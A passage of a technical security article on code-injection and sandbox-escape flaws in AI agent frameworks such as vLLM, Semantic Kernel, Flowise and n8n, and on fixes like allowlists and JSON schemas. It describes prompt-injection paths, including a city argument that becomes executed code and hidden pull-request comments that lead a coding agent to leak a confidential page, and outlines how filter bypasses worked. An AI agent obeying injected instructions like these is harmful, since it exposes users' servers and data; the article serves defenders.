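Version 2.7.0 fixed the flaw by replacing every eval() call in the tool parsers with a function that reads only data. Hatagale suggests that operators who can't upgrade block unauthenticated access to the chat interface or turn off the component that runs Llama 3 models through the Transformers library. The public records list versions 2.5.0 and earlier as affected but don't cover any versions between 2.5.0 and 2.7.0, so it's safest to assume that any version before 2.7.0 is vulnerable.

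These attacks would have worked even if the agent asked the user to approve each tool call or allowed only tools on a list, as many agents do. An agent can check a tool call only after the server returns it, and in both programs the code ran while the server was still preparing the call. Even an agent whose only tool looked up the weather could have exposed the server. Flowise, a visual builder for agents, had a related flaw in its JavaScript code, which ran a configuration setting as code in order to read it.

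Developers who search vulnerability databases for only one category of flaw may miss some cases of this problem, because more than one category accurately describes it. OpenCVE files the Xinference flaw under code injection through eval(), while vLLM's advisory calls its flaw unsafe deserialization, which means turning stored or transmitted text back into values without adequate checks.

### What ast.literal_eval accepts

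In such cases, Python programmers usually replace eval() with ast.literal_eval, which reads values written in Python's notation without running them as code.

1. Python's own parser turns the text into a syntax tree.
2. ast.literal_eval goes through the tree. It accepts literals, which are values written out directly, such as `17`, `'hotel'`, `True` and `None`. It also accepts lists, tuples, sets and dictionaries, provided that everything inside them is acceptable too.
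3. If it finds anything else, it raises an error. Otherwise it builds the value and returns it.

The syntax tree for `len('hotel')` contains a function call, so ast.literal_eval rejects the text without looking up `len`. It also rejects `(17).__class__` because reading an attribute isn't permitted, which prevents introspection. CPython's *Drop the safety claim from ast.literal_eval docs*, a change to the documentation of Python's standard implementation, describes the function as unable to look up names or call anything.

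ast.literal_eval accepts only an allowlist of syntax and never runs the code, so it is a much stronger protection than giving eval() an empty dictionary of names.

The table compares the two functions, with json.loads() alongside, on three harmless inputs.

| Text | eval() | ast.literal_eval | json.loads() |
|---|---|---|---|
| `['Paris', 3, True]` | the list | the list | error |
| `len('hotel')` | 5 | error | error |
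| `2017-10-10` | 1997 | error | error |

ast.literal_eval used to add and subtract integers. Bieber (2017) reported on Python's bug tracker that it turned `2017-10-10` into 1997 and `1+1` into 2, although the documentation said that it couldn't evaluate expressions involving operators. The problem came up in Python Fire, a library for building command-line programs, which used the function to read what people typed, so someone who typed a date got a number.

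The cause was complex numbers, which Python writes as a sum, such as `2+3j`. ast.literal_eval therefore had to accept plus and minus signs, and in Python 3 it accepted them between any two numbers. Alyssa Coghlan, a Python developer, at first treated this as a problem with the documentation, since the function's "key promise" was that it wouldn't allow arbitrary code execution. Bieber replied that another promise was that it would accept only certain kinds of value. In January 2018, Serhiy Storchaka, another Python developer, changed the function so that it now accepts such a sum only when it forms a complex number.

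Coghlan was right that the quirk was not a security hole. But a parser that silently turns a date into the number 1997 is still a bad one for an agent that books hotels, and Bieber's stricter interpretation suits tool calls better.

ast.literal_eval can't read Llama 4's format, because a tool call written as a Python function call isn't a literal. EasyDeL's parser handles this by examining the syntax tree itself. It takes the function's name from the tree as text, without calling the function, and accepts only constants, dictionaries and lists as arguments. As written, it would reject a temperature of `-5`, because Python's syntax tree represents that as a minus sign applied to 5. A strict allowlist tends to produce errors of this kind, and they are much less serious than running an attacker's code.

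### Why Python stopped calling it safe

For years, Python's documentation recommended `ast.literal_eval` for "safely evaluating strings containing Python values from untrusted sources". The function parses the text without running it, but some inputs can crash the parser or make it use excessive resources.

Storchaka (2018), in *Stack overflow when parse long expression to AST*, showed that passing a 400,000-character sum to ast.literal_eval crashed Python. The parser handles nested code with functions that call themselves, and each unfinished call takes up space on the C stack, a limited area of memory. When that space runs out, the operating system stops the whole program. He asked for the documentation to say that ast.literal_eval wasn't safe.

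Python's own dbm.dumb, a simple database module, used eval() to read its files until developers replaced the function with ast.literal_eval. Storchaka warned that some developers might now consider the module safe, "but this is not true".

Hettinger (2019), in *Ideas for making ast.literal_eval() usable*, found that a much shorter input, 301 characters of nested brackets, was also enough to raise a memory error. He compared this to a JSON reader that was safe only for inputs under 301 characters. He proposed that Python document a size limit and list the four kinds of error that programs should expect to catch.

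A program can catch a memory error, reject the input and carry on, but a crash like Storchaka's ends the program before it can respond. To keep the server running, the program has to check the input's length before parsing it or parse it in a separate process. Limiting how much the model may write helps against very long inputs, but 301 characters would fit in almost any tool call.

Python's maintainers eventually removed the word "safe" from their description of `ast.literal_eval`. They wrote in the change note that the function "was never really safe" and that fixing the crashes would take too much work for a routine repair. The new text warns that a fairly small input can exhaust memory or the C stack, that some inputs can use excessive processor time, and that calling the function on untrusted data is "not recommended". They made the same correction to the Python 3.9 documentation.

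During the discussion of Bieber's report, Neil Schemenauer had made the broader objection that ast.literal_eval exposes the parser for the entire Python language to an attacker, even though the program needs only a small part of it, and that such a large parser is likely to contain bugs. He would have preferred a very simple, heavily tested parser written for untrusted text. That seems right for a public server, and existing JSON parsers come close to it.

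### LiteLLM's crash

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1549* (2026) describes a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that gives applications a single interface to many companies' models. Users who hadn't logged in could crash LiteLLM's server because it used ast.literal_eval to read their input. The input came directly from the request, so the attack didn't depend on a model's output. The flaw, CVE-2024-10188, has a severity score of 7.5, based entirely on the loss of service, because the attack didn't let anyone read or change data.

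Tenable's *CVE-2024-10188* (2025) lists a publication date of March 20, 2025, and an EPSS score of about 0.03%. The score is a statistical estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. Attackers evidently have less to gain from crashing a server than from running programs on it, but an outage still matters to a business whose agents all depend on that server.

LiteLLM removed ast.literal_eval from the code that handles web requests, according to Wiz's *CVE-2024-10188*, and OSV lists 1.53.1.dev1 as the fixed version. Removing the call is a more lasting fix than filtering dangerous inputs, because that code no longer passes untrusted text to Python's parser.

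### JSON with a schema and a size limit

For most tool calls, `json.loads()` is the better choice. JSON has only objects, lists, strings, numbers, `true`, `false` and `null`, with no notation for function calls or attributes, so its parser is far simpler than Python's. A very large or deeply nested JSON document can still use a lot of memory or cause an error, so the program should check the length before parsing.

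json.loads() accepts any valid JSON, including a list where the tool needs a number. A schema, which declares the fields a tool accepts and the type and range of each one, can catch this. For the hotel search, a schema could require a city of at most 100 characters, between 1 and 30 nights, and amenities from a fixed list. The program should reject a call that doesn't fit, or ask the model to try again, instead of trying looser parsers until one accepts the text. vLLM's eval() call was the last step in a sequence of that kind.

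A server can also enforce the schema as the model writes, by blocking any word that would break the format. According to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, vLLM does this when a request names the function to call, though it guarantees only "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one". When the model decides whether to call a tool, the parser works from raw text and the arguments may not fit the schema. One version of the guide warned that vLLM accepted OpenAI's strict setting but ignored it, so a developer who moved an agent from OpenAI to vLLM could have lost the guarantee that arguments fit the schema without seeing an error.

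ast.literal_eval is adequate when the text is Python-style data that JSON can't represent or that the model insists on writing, the program limits its length, and a crash would do little harm. A script on a developer's own computer meets these conditions, and so does a worker process that restarts automatically. A server shared by many users generally doesn't. Trying json.loads() first and ast.literal_eval second, as the zen-coder copy does, is a reasonable compromise for models that mix the two notations, but it still needs a length check.

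None of these parsers makes a value safe to use afterwards. In May 2025 zuxin666 (2025) posted a script for testing vLLM's parser for xLAM, a family of models from Salesforce. The parser reads tool calls with json.loads() and never runs them, but one of the script's example tools is a calculator that passes the extracted string to eval(). A schema that only requires a string wouldn't prevent this. The risk is small in a test on the developer's own machine, but an agent built on the same pattern would have the same flaw as PraisonAI's calculator.

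## Semantic Kernel's search filter, where a city name became code

Microsoft's researchers built their hotel finder to demonstrate CVE-2026-26030, a flaw they had found in Semantic Kernel's search tool. The tool pasted the model's arguments into a line of Python and ran it with eval(). Their write-up also covers CVE-2026-25592, a flaw in how Semantic Kernel moved files out of a sandbox.

### From a city to a line of Python

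The agent keeps its hotels in an in-memory vector store. Each hotel's record has details such as the city, and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Comparing embeddings can match "near museums" with a hotel "close to the Louvre", but it could also return a similar hotel in Lyon to a user who asked for Paris, so the search filters the hotels by city first.

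Microsoft describes what happens when a user types "Find hotels in Paris":

1. The model calls the search tool and gives "Paris" as the city.
2. Semantic Kernel pastes that value between quotation marks in a template, which produces the text `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`. A lambda is a short Python function without a name. This one takes a hotel, x, and returns True if its city is Paris.
3. Semantic Kernel checks the text for forbidden code and passes it to eval(), which turns it into a working function.
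4. The search applies the function to the stored hotels and ranks those that pass by how closely their embeddings match the request.

The apostrophe in L'Aquila ends the string early and only causes an error. But if the value is `Paris' or x.city == 'Rome`, the template adds the last quotation mark and the line becomes `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris' or x.city == 'Rome'`.

The agent would now return hotels in both cities. The model supplied a single string, as the tool's description required, but Python treated part of it as code. An attacker can put a function call in place of the comparison with Rome. Python evaluates the part after "or" whenever the part before it is false, so the call would run for any hotel outside Paris.

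SQL injection works the same way, and its remedy, sending the value separately from the code, also works in Python. A programmer can write the filter as `lambda x: x.city == wanted` and pass the city to `eval()` as the value of `wanted` in its dictionary of names, so the code stays the same whatever the model supplies.

In later source code (Microsoft, 2025), Semantic Kernel's developers chose another repair, which passes the value through Python's repr() function before inserting it into the template. repr() writes a value the way a programmer would write it in code, so L'Aquila becomes `"L'Aquila"`, in double quotation marks. If the value contains both kinds of quotation mark, repr() adds backslashes so that Python treats the marks inside the value as text. Python therefore reads the whole value as a string.

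### Which agents were vulnerable

The attack worked only if the attacker could influence the agent's input through prompt injection and the agent used the search tool with the in-memory store in its default configuration. GitHub's *GHSA-XJW9-4GW8-4RQX* (2026) lists every version of the Python package before 1.39.4 as affected, but lambda filters were added only in version 1.34, in June 2025, so much older versions may not have had this flaw.

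The official workaround for anyone who couldn't upgrade was to avoid the in-memory store in production. Microsoft's documentation describes the store as useful for prototypes and for work that needs high speed, so a developer could reasonably have used it in a finished product.

An attacker might not need a model. Microsoft's security notice for the flaw (*GitHub*, 2026) describes an application that lets users submit whole filters over the network. Using repr() on individual values doesn't help there, because the user supplies the entire line. Semantic Kernel also needed a reliable check on the finished line.

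### Three defences that failed

Semantic Kernel's developers had expected someone to try this and had built in three protections. Before running a filter, the framework used Python's parser to turn the text into a syntax tree, which it then inspected.

The check accepted only lambda expressions, which kept out import statements and class definitions. But the part of a lambda after the colon can be any expression, including a chain of function calls. Microsoft's researchers put their whole attack there, and it passed the check because the text was still a valid lambda.

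The framework also searched the tree for dangerous names, such as eval, exec and open, and rejected any filter that contained one. The researchers' expression used none of the listed names. The blocklist did not include the attribute that holds a class's name, which lets an attacker search for a particular class, or the methods for loading a module and running a system command.

The researchers noticed another gap, which their attack didn't need. The check looked at names and attributes but ignored square brackets, which Python uses to look up an item, as in `prices['Paris']`. A forbidden name inside the brackets would have passed because it is a piece of text there. Brackets can't fetch the class of an ordinary Python object, although Microsoft's illustration suggests they can. But they could fetch something dangerous from a dictionary that already contained it, so the gap was real.

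Finally, the framework ran the filter with the built-ins removed. The researchers got around this by starting from an empty tuple and using introspection to find a class that loads modules. Removing the built-ins and blocking their names both stop an attacker from using a built-in directly, so an attack that avoids the built-ins gets past both protections.

The finished attack opened the calculator program on the Windows computer running the agent. A single prompt was enough.

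Other agent software has relied on blocklists too. The workflow tool n8n checks a syntax tree against one, according to Pillar Security's *n8n sandbox escape*. MS-Agent, a framework from the Chinese model community ModelScope, searched the text of system commands for forbidden patterns. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントフレームワーク「MS-Agent」に脆弱性、任意コマンド実行の恐れ* (2026) reports that putting quotation marks inside a command's name could bypass this check.

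### What the repaired filter accepts

Microsoft describes the repair as four layers:

1. An allowlist of syntax permits comparisons, "and" and "or", arithmetic, literals and similar harmless constructs.
2. An allowlist of functions limits what a filter can call.
3. A blocklist of attributes rejects those that lead from a value to its class and on to other classes.
4. A restriction on names allows only the lambda's own parameter, such as x.

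The syntax tree of the filter `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris' and x.price < 200` contains two comparisons joined by "and", two attributes of x, a string and a number. All of these are permitted, so the filter runs.

`lambda x: type(x.city) == 'Paris'` is harmless but useless, since it compares a class with a string and is never true. The repaired check rejects it because `type` is a name other than `x`. `lambda x: x.__class__ == 'Hotel'` is equally harmless, but it contains only a comparison, the name `x` and an attribute, so only the attribute blocklist stops it.

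If the allowlist omits a harmless function, someone's legitimate filter fails and the developers can add the function later. The attribute layer is a blocklist, so it still has the old weakness. Semantic Kernel could probably have used an allowlist there too, because developers declare the fields of their records when they set up the store, so the framework knows that a hotel has a city and a price. That allowlist would also have needed a few attributes for common text operations. An omission from the attribute blocklist should still matter less than before, because an attacker who found one could call only the permitted functions.

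The layers seem to have been added in stages. According to NewReleases, a site that tracks software updates, version 1.39.2 "inversed the filter logic" for in-memory stores in January 2026. This may have been the switch from a blocklist to an allowlist. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) links the fix in version 1.39.4 to a change that blocks dangerous attribute names. Miggo's *CVE-2026-26030*, a security company's analysis of the patch, also reports a new list of blocked attributes. If the January change did introduce the allowlist, attackers could still use attributes to get around it until the February fix.

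The developers changed the filter again on March 12, according to a list of code changes copied by Morph (2026), and released the change in version 1.41.0. They called it a "refinement", which could mean a tighter check or fewer rejected filters. Microsoft considers version 1.39.4 sufficient, but anyone upgrading anyway might as well install a later one.

### A filter that never becomes code

Semantic Kernel's default filter only tests whether a field equals a value, which doesn't require eval(). A fixed comparison function could take the field "city", the operator "equals" and the value "Paris" as data. It would check that the records have a "city" field, look up "equals" in a short list of allowed comparisons, and compare each hotel's city with the value. It would handle a name with an apostrophe, such as L'Aquila, and would compare an attacker's expression with the city names as plain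 text, finding no match.

The check on the field's name matters because a function that fetched any requested attribute could expose the attributes that introspection relies on.

With Semantic Kernel's older filters, a programmer would write `equal_to("category", "AI")`, passing the field and the value as separate arguments. Microsoft's *Semantic Kernel Python Gets a Major Vector Store Upgrade* (2025) announced lambda filters as a replacement that was easier to read and "type-safe", because a code editor could complete field names and catch errors during development. These advantages apply when a programmer writes the filter, but the search tool builds its filter as text while the agent is running, so a code editor can't catch mistakes in it.

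Fixed operators can also handle fairly complicated searches. Hasura, which makes software for querying data, has a standard set that includes equality, greater than, less than, membership of a list and several tests on text. Open Policy Agent's *UCAST Syntax* describes a way of writing filters as JSON, in which "and", "or" and "not" combine smaller conditions. Operators and combinations like these are enough to search for documents about AI with a score above 0.8 and a confidence between 0.5 and 0.9. But users can't make calculations that the developers didn't plan for, such as dividing a hotel room's price by its size.

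A developer who needs that flexibility can evaluate the syntax tree directly. IPython, an interactive version of Python, has a function that evaluates the tree piece by piece under a chosen policy and calls the standard eval() only if the policy is "dangerous". Semantic Kernel instead checks the tree and then has Python run the whole expression, so anything the check misses will run. An evaluator that handles each operation itself can leave out the dangerous ones, but it still has to limit which attributes and functions an expression can use.

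### Was the model at fault?

Microsoft argues that the model "isn't the issue" because it turned language into tool calls, as designed. Microsoft instead faults the framework for trusting the result.

There is good evidence for the second part. The apostrophe in an ordinary user's request for hotels in L'Aquila could have triggered the same error in the template. Applications that accepted filters directly from users were vulnerable even without a model. The fix changed only the framework, and Microsoft had little to gain from blaming its own framework.

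The claim that the model behaved "exactly as designed" is less convincing. In Microsoft's demonstration, the attacker typed a prompt demanding a search with a particular argument, and the model arguably just followed it. In an indirect injection, the model would follow instructions from a stranger's web page instead of its user's, which its developers train it not to do. Models resisted most such attempts in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported, so a model that complies has made a mistake. With a safe filter, though, that mistake would only have led to a search for a nonexistent city.

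Microsoft concludes that "your LLM is not a security boundary". A security boundary is a barrier meant to stop attackers from crossing without permission, such as the one between two users' accounts. A model that usually refuses hostile instructions can't provide one, because an attacker can keep rewording the request. Microsoft therefore advises developers to judge the possible damage by the agent's tools. This is good advice, provided that they check the code inside each tool and not just its name.

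### What filters around the model can add

Microsoft still recommends model-level protections, including instructions about how the model should behave and filters for hostile text. These make attacks less likely to succeed and can help with problems that no fix to eval() would solve, such as an injected instruction to email someone's private files. They may also alert defenders to failed attacks.

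Semantic Kernel already had some of these protections for its prompts. Microsoft (2024) decided that the framework should treat input variables and function results as unsafe by default and encode them before adding them to a prompt. It also planned to support outside tools such as Prompt Shields, which checks for injection attempts. The search filter needed similar protection for values passed from the model into a program, but lacked it.

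Developers can also check the tool call itself with Microsoft's "function invocation filter", which runs whenever the agent calls a function and has access to the arguments. In the hotel agent, a filter that rejected any city not in the database would have stopped the attack through the city name even before the patch. This check doesn't depend on a model detecting hostile text, but developers have to write one for each tool.

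It is easy to apply protections like this to some tools and miss others. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes a gap in Microsoft's software for connecting agents to Azure DevOps, a service where programmers store and review code. Microsoft had added spotlighting, which puts markers around outside text so that the model can distinguish that text from its instructions. The tools that return wiki pages and build logs used spotlighting, but the tool that returns a pull request, a proposed change to the code, did not.

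A pull request's description can contain a comment that the web page hides but the agent receives in full. Manifold Security, the company that found this gap, hid instructions in such a comment and had a reviewer's agent examine the change. The agent read a confidential page in another project and posted its contents where the attacker could see them. The attack worked with two different coding agents, both of which had permission to use tools without asking. Spotlighting might have prevented it, but even where developers apply it everywhere, it works only if the model follows the markers.

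Microsoft acknowledges that attackers may get past the protections around a model, and tells organisations to also monitor the computer the agent runs on. An agent that searches for hotels has no obvious reason to open a command line, so security software can treat that as suspicious, although the attacker's code is already running by then.

### Why the severity scores differ

The public records differ slightly on how severe the flaw is. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) gives it a severity score of 10, while Microsoft's security notice and GitLab give it 9.9. All three describe an attack that works over a network, is easy to carry out and requires an ordinary account.

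Those terms produce a score of 9.9. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) lists its two parts, 6.0 for the damage and 3.1 for how easy the flaw is to exploit. The CVSS formula adds them, multiplies the total by 1.08 because the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable software, and rounds up to one decimal place. If the attacker needed no account, the second part would be 3.9 and the score would be the maximum of 10, so MITRE's figure doesn't match its own description of the attack.

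Whether an attacker needs an account depends on the application, because Semantic Kernel is a library and the developer who builds an agent with it decides who can use that agent. In its notice, Microsoft says both that any logged-in attacker could exploit the flaw and that an attacker wouldn't need to sign in. A score of 10 would suit a hotel finder that is open to the public, and 9.9 would suit one that requires a login, but both need the patch urgently.

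The notice also includes a lower figure, 8.6, which reflects the official fix and the lack of a proven attack when Microsoft published the notice in March 2026. That figure is now out of date because, in May, Microsoft published its account of the attack and released the vulnerable hotel agent as a security exercise that anyone can download. Changing the formula's setting from "unproven" to "proof of concept" raises the result to 8.9.

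The notice listed no known attacks and rated exploitation as unlikely. Upgrading doesn't reveal whether someone attacked the agent beforehand, so Microsoft recommends examining the whole period in which a vulnerable version was installed. Signs of an attack include unexpected programs started by the agent and unexplained network connections. An organisation that finds any should replace every password and access key the agent could reach.

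## JavaScript evaluated on the server: Flowise and n8n

Flowise and n8n let people build agents and automated workflows by connecting boxes, called nodes, on a screen. Both run on Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on a server. Flowise used JavaScript's Function constructor to read a settings string, much as vLLM used eval() to read tool calls. n8n's problem was harder because it runs users' JavaScript on purpose and has to isolate that code from the rest of the server.

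### eval() and the Function constructor

JavaScript's `eval()` runs text as code in the place where the program calls it, so that code can read and change local variables. If a function has a local variable `price` with the value 40, calling `eval('price * 2')` inside that function returns 80. The `Function` constructor builds a new function from the text, and that function can use only its own variables and global ones. `Function('return price * 2')()` therefore fails, because `price` is local to the original function.

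*FlowiseAI Custom MCP Node Remote Code Execution*, an analysis of the Flowise flaw by the security company SonicWall, calls the constructor "functionally identical" to eval(). The two do differ in which variables they can access, but this rarely helps the defender, because global variables alone can be enough to take over a server.

How much damage the code can do depends on where it runs. A browser lets a web page's code change the page and contact websites, but doesn't let it start programs, and normally lets it open only files the user has picked. Browsers have to be this strict because they run code from every site a person visits. Programmers use Node.js to run their own code, so it includes modules for reading and writing files (fs) and for starting programs (child_process). Any JavaScript that can access these modules has the same permissions as the server.

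Node.js's usual function for loading modules is local to each file, so code run through `Function()` can't call it by name. But attackers can reach the module loader through `process`, a global object that represents the running program.

### Flowise's settings string

Flowise's CustomMCP node connects an agent to an MCP server using settings that the user types in. Flowise accepted a looser notation than JSON for these settings. For example, `{name: 'hotels', retries: 3}` is a valid JavaScript object but not valid JSON.

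To convert the settings to JSON, Flowise put the word "return" in front of the string, passed the result to Function() and called the resulting function. This worked for ordinary settings, but it would also have turned `{retries: 1 + 2}` into an object with `retries` set to 3. A function call in the same position would have run too.

GCVE's *GHSA-3GCM-F6QX-FF7P* (2025), a public database's copy of Flowise's advisory, describes the string's path from a web request to the constructor. Flowise filled in any template variables along the way but never checked the contents. The request in the advisory makes the node list the MCP server's actions, so an attacker did not need a model or a finished agent. Kim SooHyun, who reported the flaw, used such a request to create a marker file on the server.

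Flowise 3.0.6 replaced Function() with JSON5.parse(), a change identified by Miggo and described by SonicWall as a single line. JSON5 extends JSON to permit unquoted names and single quotation marks, but it has no syntax for function calls or addition. The hotel settings above therefore still work, while `1 + 2` causes an error. The fix could be this simple because the node only needed data.

The flaw, CVE-2025-59528, has a severity score of 10. OSV's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025) shows that the score assumes an attacker with no account, although Flowise's advisory lists an API token as the attack's only requirement. The two differ because, according to SonicWall, Flowise requires a token only if the operator has set up authentication, and many operators haven't.

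Flowise published its advisory in September 2025, but JFrog, another security company, had already described what appears to be the same flaw on August 14. JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001379925* (2025) names the same web address, settings string and constructor, but uses a different identifier, CVE-2025-55346. Flowise's advisory lists only version 3.0.5 as affected, while SonicWall's range starts at 2.2.7-patch.1. The wider range is the safer assumption for anyone with an old installation.

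### Attacks on Flowise in 2026

VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on software, used its canaries to detect the first exploitation of the flaw in April 2026, more than six months after the fix. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026), an article about another agent builder, describes these canaries as real, vulnerable installations that VulnCheck runs to see what attackers do.

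Caitlin Condon, VulnCheck's vice president of security research, said in a notice quoted in Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* that all the exploitation activity up to then had come from a single Starlink satellite internet address. VulnCheck also counted between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise installations on the public internet, but nobody knew how many still had the flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Flowise Vulnerability in Attacker Crosshairs*.

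This is good evidence that somebody was trying the attack, but it doesn't show how many real servers they broke into. SonicWall lists what attackers do after getting in, such as reading API keys and database passwords, but doesn't describe any victim. It also gives an EPSS score of about 84%, compared with about 0.03% for LiteLLM's crash. According to The Hacker News (2026), attackers had already exploited two other Flowise flaws.

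One of those two, CVE-2025-8943, is in the same feature. An MCP server is often a program on the same machine, so the settings can include a command for starting it. JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001380578* (2025) explains that the feature is designed to run system commands, and that some versions of Flowise required no login by default. Changing the parser didn't affect this vulnerability, because a command can be passed as ordinary data.

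Flowise tried to restrict the commands with blocklists, but attackers could get around them. NVD (2026) describes a June 2026 flaw in which Flowise blocked the short spelling of a command's option but not the long one. By August it blocked both spellings. However, OSV's *CVE-2026-69263* (2026) reports that an attacker could still turn on the option through an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program.

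Obsidian Security's *1-Click RCE in Flowise (CVE-2026-40933)* found that an attacker could also put the command in a ready-made agent design, and that importing the design was enough to run it. It recommends turning off local MCP servers if security matters more than the feature. Flowise's hosted service, Flowise Cloud, had already turned them off. The repair to the parser seems to work, but people who can edit this node's settings may still be able to run programs on a self-hosted server.

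### n8n's filter for expressions

n8n connects services such as email, databases and language models. A field in a workflow can contain an expression, which is JavaScript between double braces. Pillar Security gives the example `{{ $json.email.toLowerCase() }}`, which takes an email address from the previous step and puts it in lower case. JSON5 would be no use here, because users want the code to run.

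n8n passed the text between the braces to Function(), as Nehorai (2026), in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*, explains. Expressions ran in the same Node.js process as the server itself, so n8n tried to filter out anything dangerous first.

The most important property for the filter to block was `constructor`, which refers to the function that creates values of a given type. For example, `(17).constructor.name` returns "Number", much as Python's introspection returns "int". For an ordinary function, `constructor` refers to the Function constructor. An expression that reaches the Function constructor can use it to run new text as code, and the filter never examines that text.

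Nehorai, who works for JFrog, describes several layers of protection:

1. n8n replaced dangerous global objects with empty or harmless versions. The substitute for `process`, for example, contained details such as the type of computer but no way to load modules.
2. A text search rejected any expression with a dot followed by "constructor".
3. n8n's parsing library, Tournament, turned the expression into a syntax tree and applied three checks. One blocked a list of property names, including `constructor`. Another dealt with `this`, a keyword that can give a function access to the real global objects, by pointing it at a harmless object. The last restricted the dollar sign, which n8n reserves for workflow data.

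### The with statement

Nehorai's attack, CVE-2026-1470, used JavaScript's `with` statement, an old feature that lets the programmer leave out the name of an object. Inside a block that begins `with (Math)`, `PI` means `Math.PI`. JavaScript's documentation discourages the feature because it makes code confusing, and the language's strict mode bans it. n8n didn't run expressions in strict mode, and its parser accepted `with`.

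The `with` statement confuses people because a name on its own could be either a variable or a property of the object. n8n's filter had the same problem because it looked for forbidden properties after a dot or inside square brackets. In a `with` block, `constructor` can stand alone, and the syntax tree then records it as a variable.

n8n still rejected the name if the expression had no variable called `constructor`, so Nehorai declared a decoy variable with that name and set it to a harmless string. When the expression ran, JavaScript checked the `with` object before the variable and found the real property. The first demonstration only returned the number 1337, and a later one printed the server's environment variables.

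Unlike Semantic Kernel's blocklist, which failed because it lacked some dangerous names, n8n's included the right name but missed one way of writing it. Adding names wouldn't have helped, because the filter checked the expression before it ran, and a name in a `with` block gets its meaning only while the code is running.

Anyone whose account could create workflows could carry out the attack. The code ran in n8n's main process, so the attacker gained control of the whole installation. The flaw has a severity score of 9.9 and also affected n8n's cloud service. Nehorai lists 1.123.17, 2.4.5 and 2.5.1 as the fixed versions for self-hosted servers.

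### The Python filter

Users who need more than an expression can write a whole program in n8n's Code node, including in Python. n8n checked Python code with a separate filter that looked very strict. It banned all imports by default, along with 22 built-ins, including eval(), open() and getattr(), which fetches an attribute by name. n8n then ran the program with exec(), leaving the other built-ins available.

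Nehorai got past this filter by combining two ordinary features of Python (CVE-2026-0863). One was string formatting, which can read attributes without the filter detecting it. Nehorai first used it to print the filter's settings. But formatting produces only text, which a program can't call as a function.

Error objects supplied the missing step. Since version 3.10, when a program looks up an attribute that doesn't exist, Python attaches the object it was searching to the error. Suppose a hotel record has an owner, and the program uses formatting to look up an attribute the owner doesn't have. Python raises an error with the owner attached, and the program can catch it and take out the actual owner object instead of a description. In effect, this restores the banned getattr(). By repeating the trick, Nehorai moved from an error to Python's internal records of the running program, and from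 there to the operating-system module.

Nehorai sees this as a general weakness of filters based on syntax trees, because a new version of the language can break an assumption that used to be true. That's fair, but Python 3.10 came out in 2021, before n8n's Python runner, so the developers could have known about the change.

The attacker again needed an account that could create workflows, but the consequences depended on how the operator had set up n8n. In "internal" mode, n8n runs the Python program as a separate process on the main server, so an attacker who escapes the filter can take over the whole installation. In the recommended "external" mode, the program runs in a separate container, and the attacker would need another flaw to escape it. The score of 8.5 is for internal mode. The fixed versions are 1.123.14, 2.3.5 and 2.4.2.

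When n8n announced version 2.0, it said that Code node programs run in isolated environments by default. Nehorai's result shows that operators need to know what kind of isolation they have, because a separate process on the main server protects much less than a separate container.

### A year of bypasses

The `with` attack was one of a series that began in December 2025 with CVE-2025-68613. In *n8n RCE(s)*, fatihhcelik describes finding that flaw and then bypassing two of n8n's fixes. When fatihhcelik found the flaw, n8n did not restrict `this`, so an expression could define an ordinary function, call it immediately and use `this` to get the real `process` object instead of the harmless substitute. GCVE (2025) records that the flaw is on the list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

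n8n responded with the check on `this` and added three names to its list of forbidden properties. fatihhcelik got around the repair with a different kind of quotation mark. JavaScript programmers can read a hotel's city as `hotel.city`, as `hotel['city']` or with backticks, as ``hotel[`city`]``. The filter checked the first two directly. It was supposed to send anything more complicated to another check that ran along with the expression, but it skipped types of code whose names ended in "Literal", on the assumption that it had already dealt with them. The parser's name for text in backticks is TemplateLiteral, so neither check looked at it.

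Pillar Security found the same gap and reported it on December 21. Its attack also used an arrow function, a shorter function syntax that the check on `this` didn't cover. n8n released a fix two days later, and Pillar Security bypassed it the next day. The new attack set a forbidden property by passing its name as an argument to a standard JavaScript function, which worked because the filter checked property names but not arguments.

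After n8n changed the filter to check every property name it couldn't verify in advance, fatihhcelik found another way past it. JavaScript can also copy a property into a variable through destructuring, as in `const { city } = hotel`. The filter checked the property name if it was plain or in ordinary quotation marks, but it couldn't resolve a name in backticks and let it through.

Nguyen instead writes in *CVE-2026-25049* that no layer checked destructuring. fatihhcelik's explanation is probably right for the code after the second repair, because the blog post shows the part of the filter that handles destructuring. Nguyen may be describing an earlier version of the code.

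n8n collected these bypasses under one identifier, CVE-2026-25049, and disclosed them on February 4, 2026. This has made the advice on upgrading confusing. Pillar Security tells users to install 2.4.0 or later, which contains the fix for its own attacks, but MITRE (2026) lists 1.123.17 and 2.5.2 as the fixed versions. Someone who stopped at 2.4.0 would still have had the `with` flaw, and probably some of the other bypasses.

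As before, the attacker needed permission to create or edit workflows, and the code ran in the main process. Nguyen argues that the attack was "effectively unauthenticated" because of webhooks, which are web addresses that start a workflow when visited. An attacker could put the malicious expression in a workflow, attach a public webhook and trigger the code from anywhere without logging in. This is a slight overstatement, since someone with permission still has to set up the workflow. But a webhook would let an attacker trigger the code again after losing access to the account.

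More escapes followed. n8n's advisory for CVE-2026-27577, reproduced in Corgea's *n8n*, also dates from February and begins with the same sentence as the advisory for CVE-2026-25049. NVD's *CVE-2026-65591 Detail* describes another escape, from July, in the code that handles property names in square brackets. fatihhcelik's first bypass was in the same code.

Finding these gaps, which can give an attacker control of a server, took skill but not much time. SecureLayer7, another security company that got past the first repair, reports more than four hours of testing and over 150 failed attempts.

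### Moving expressions out of the server's process

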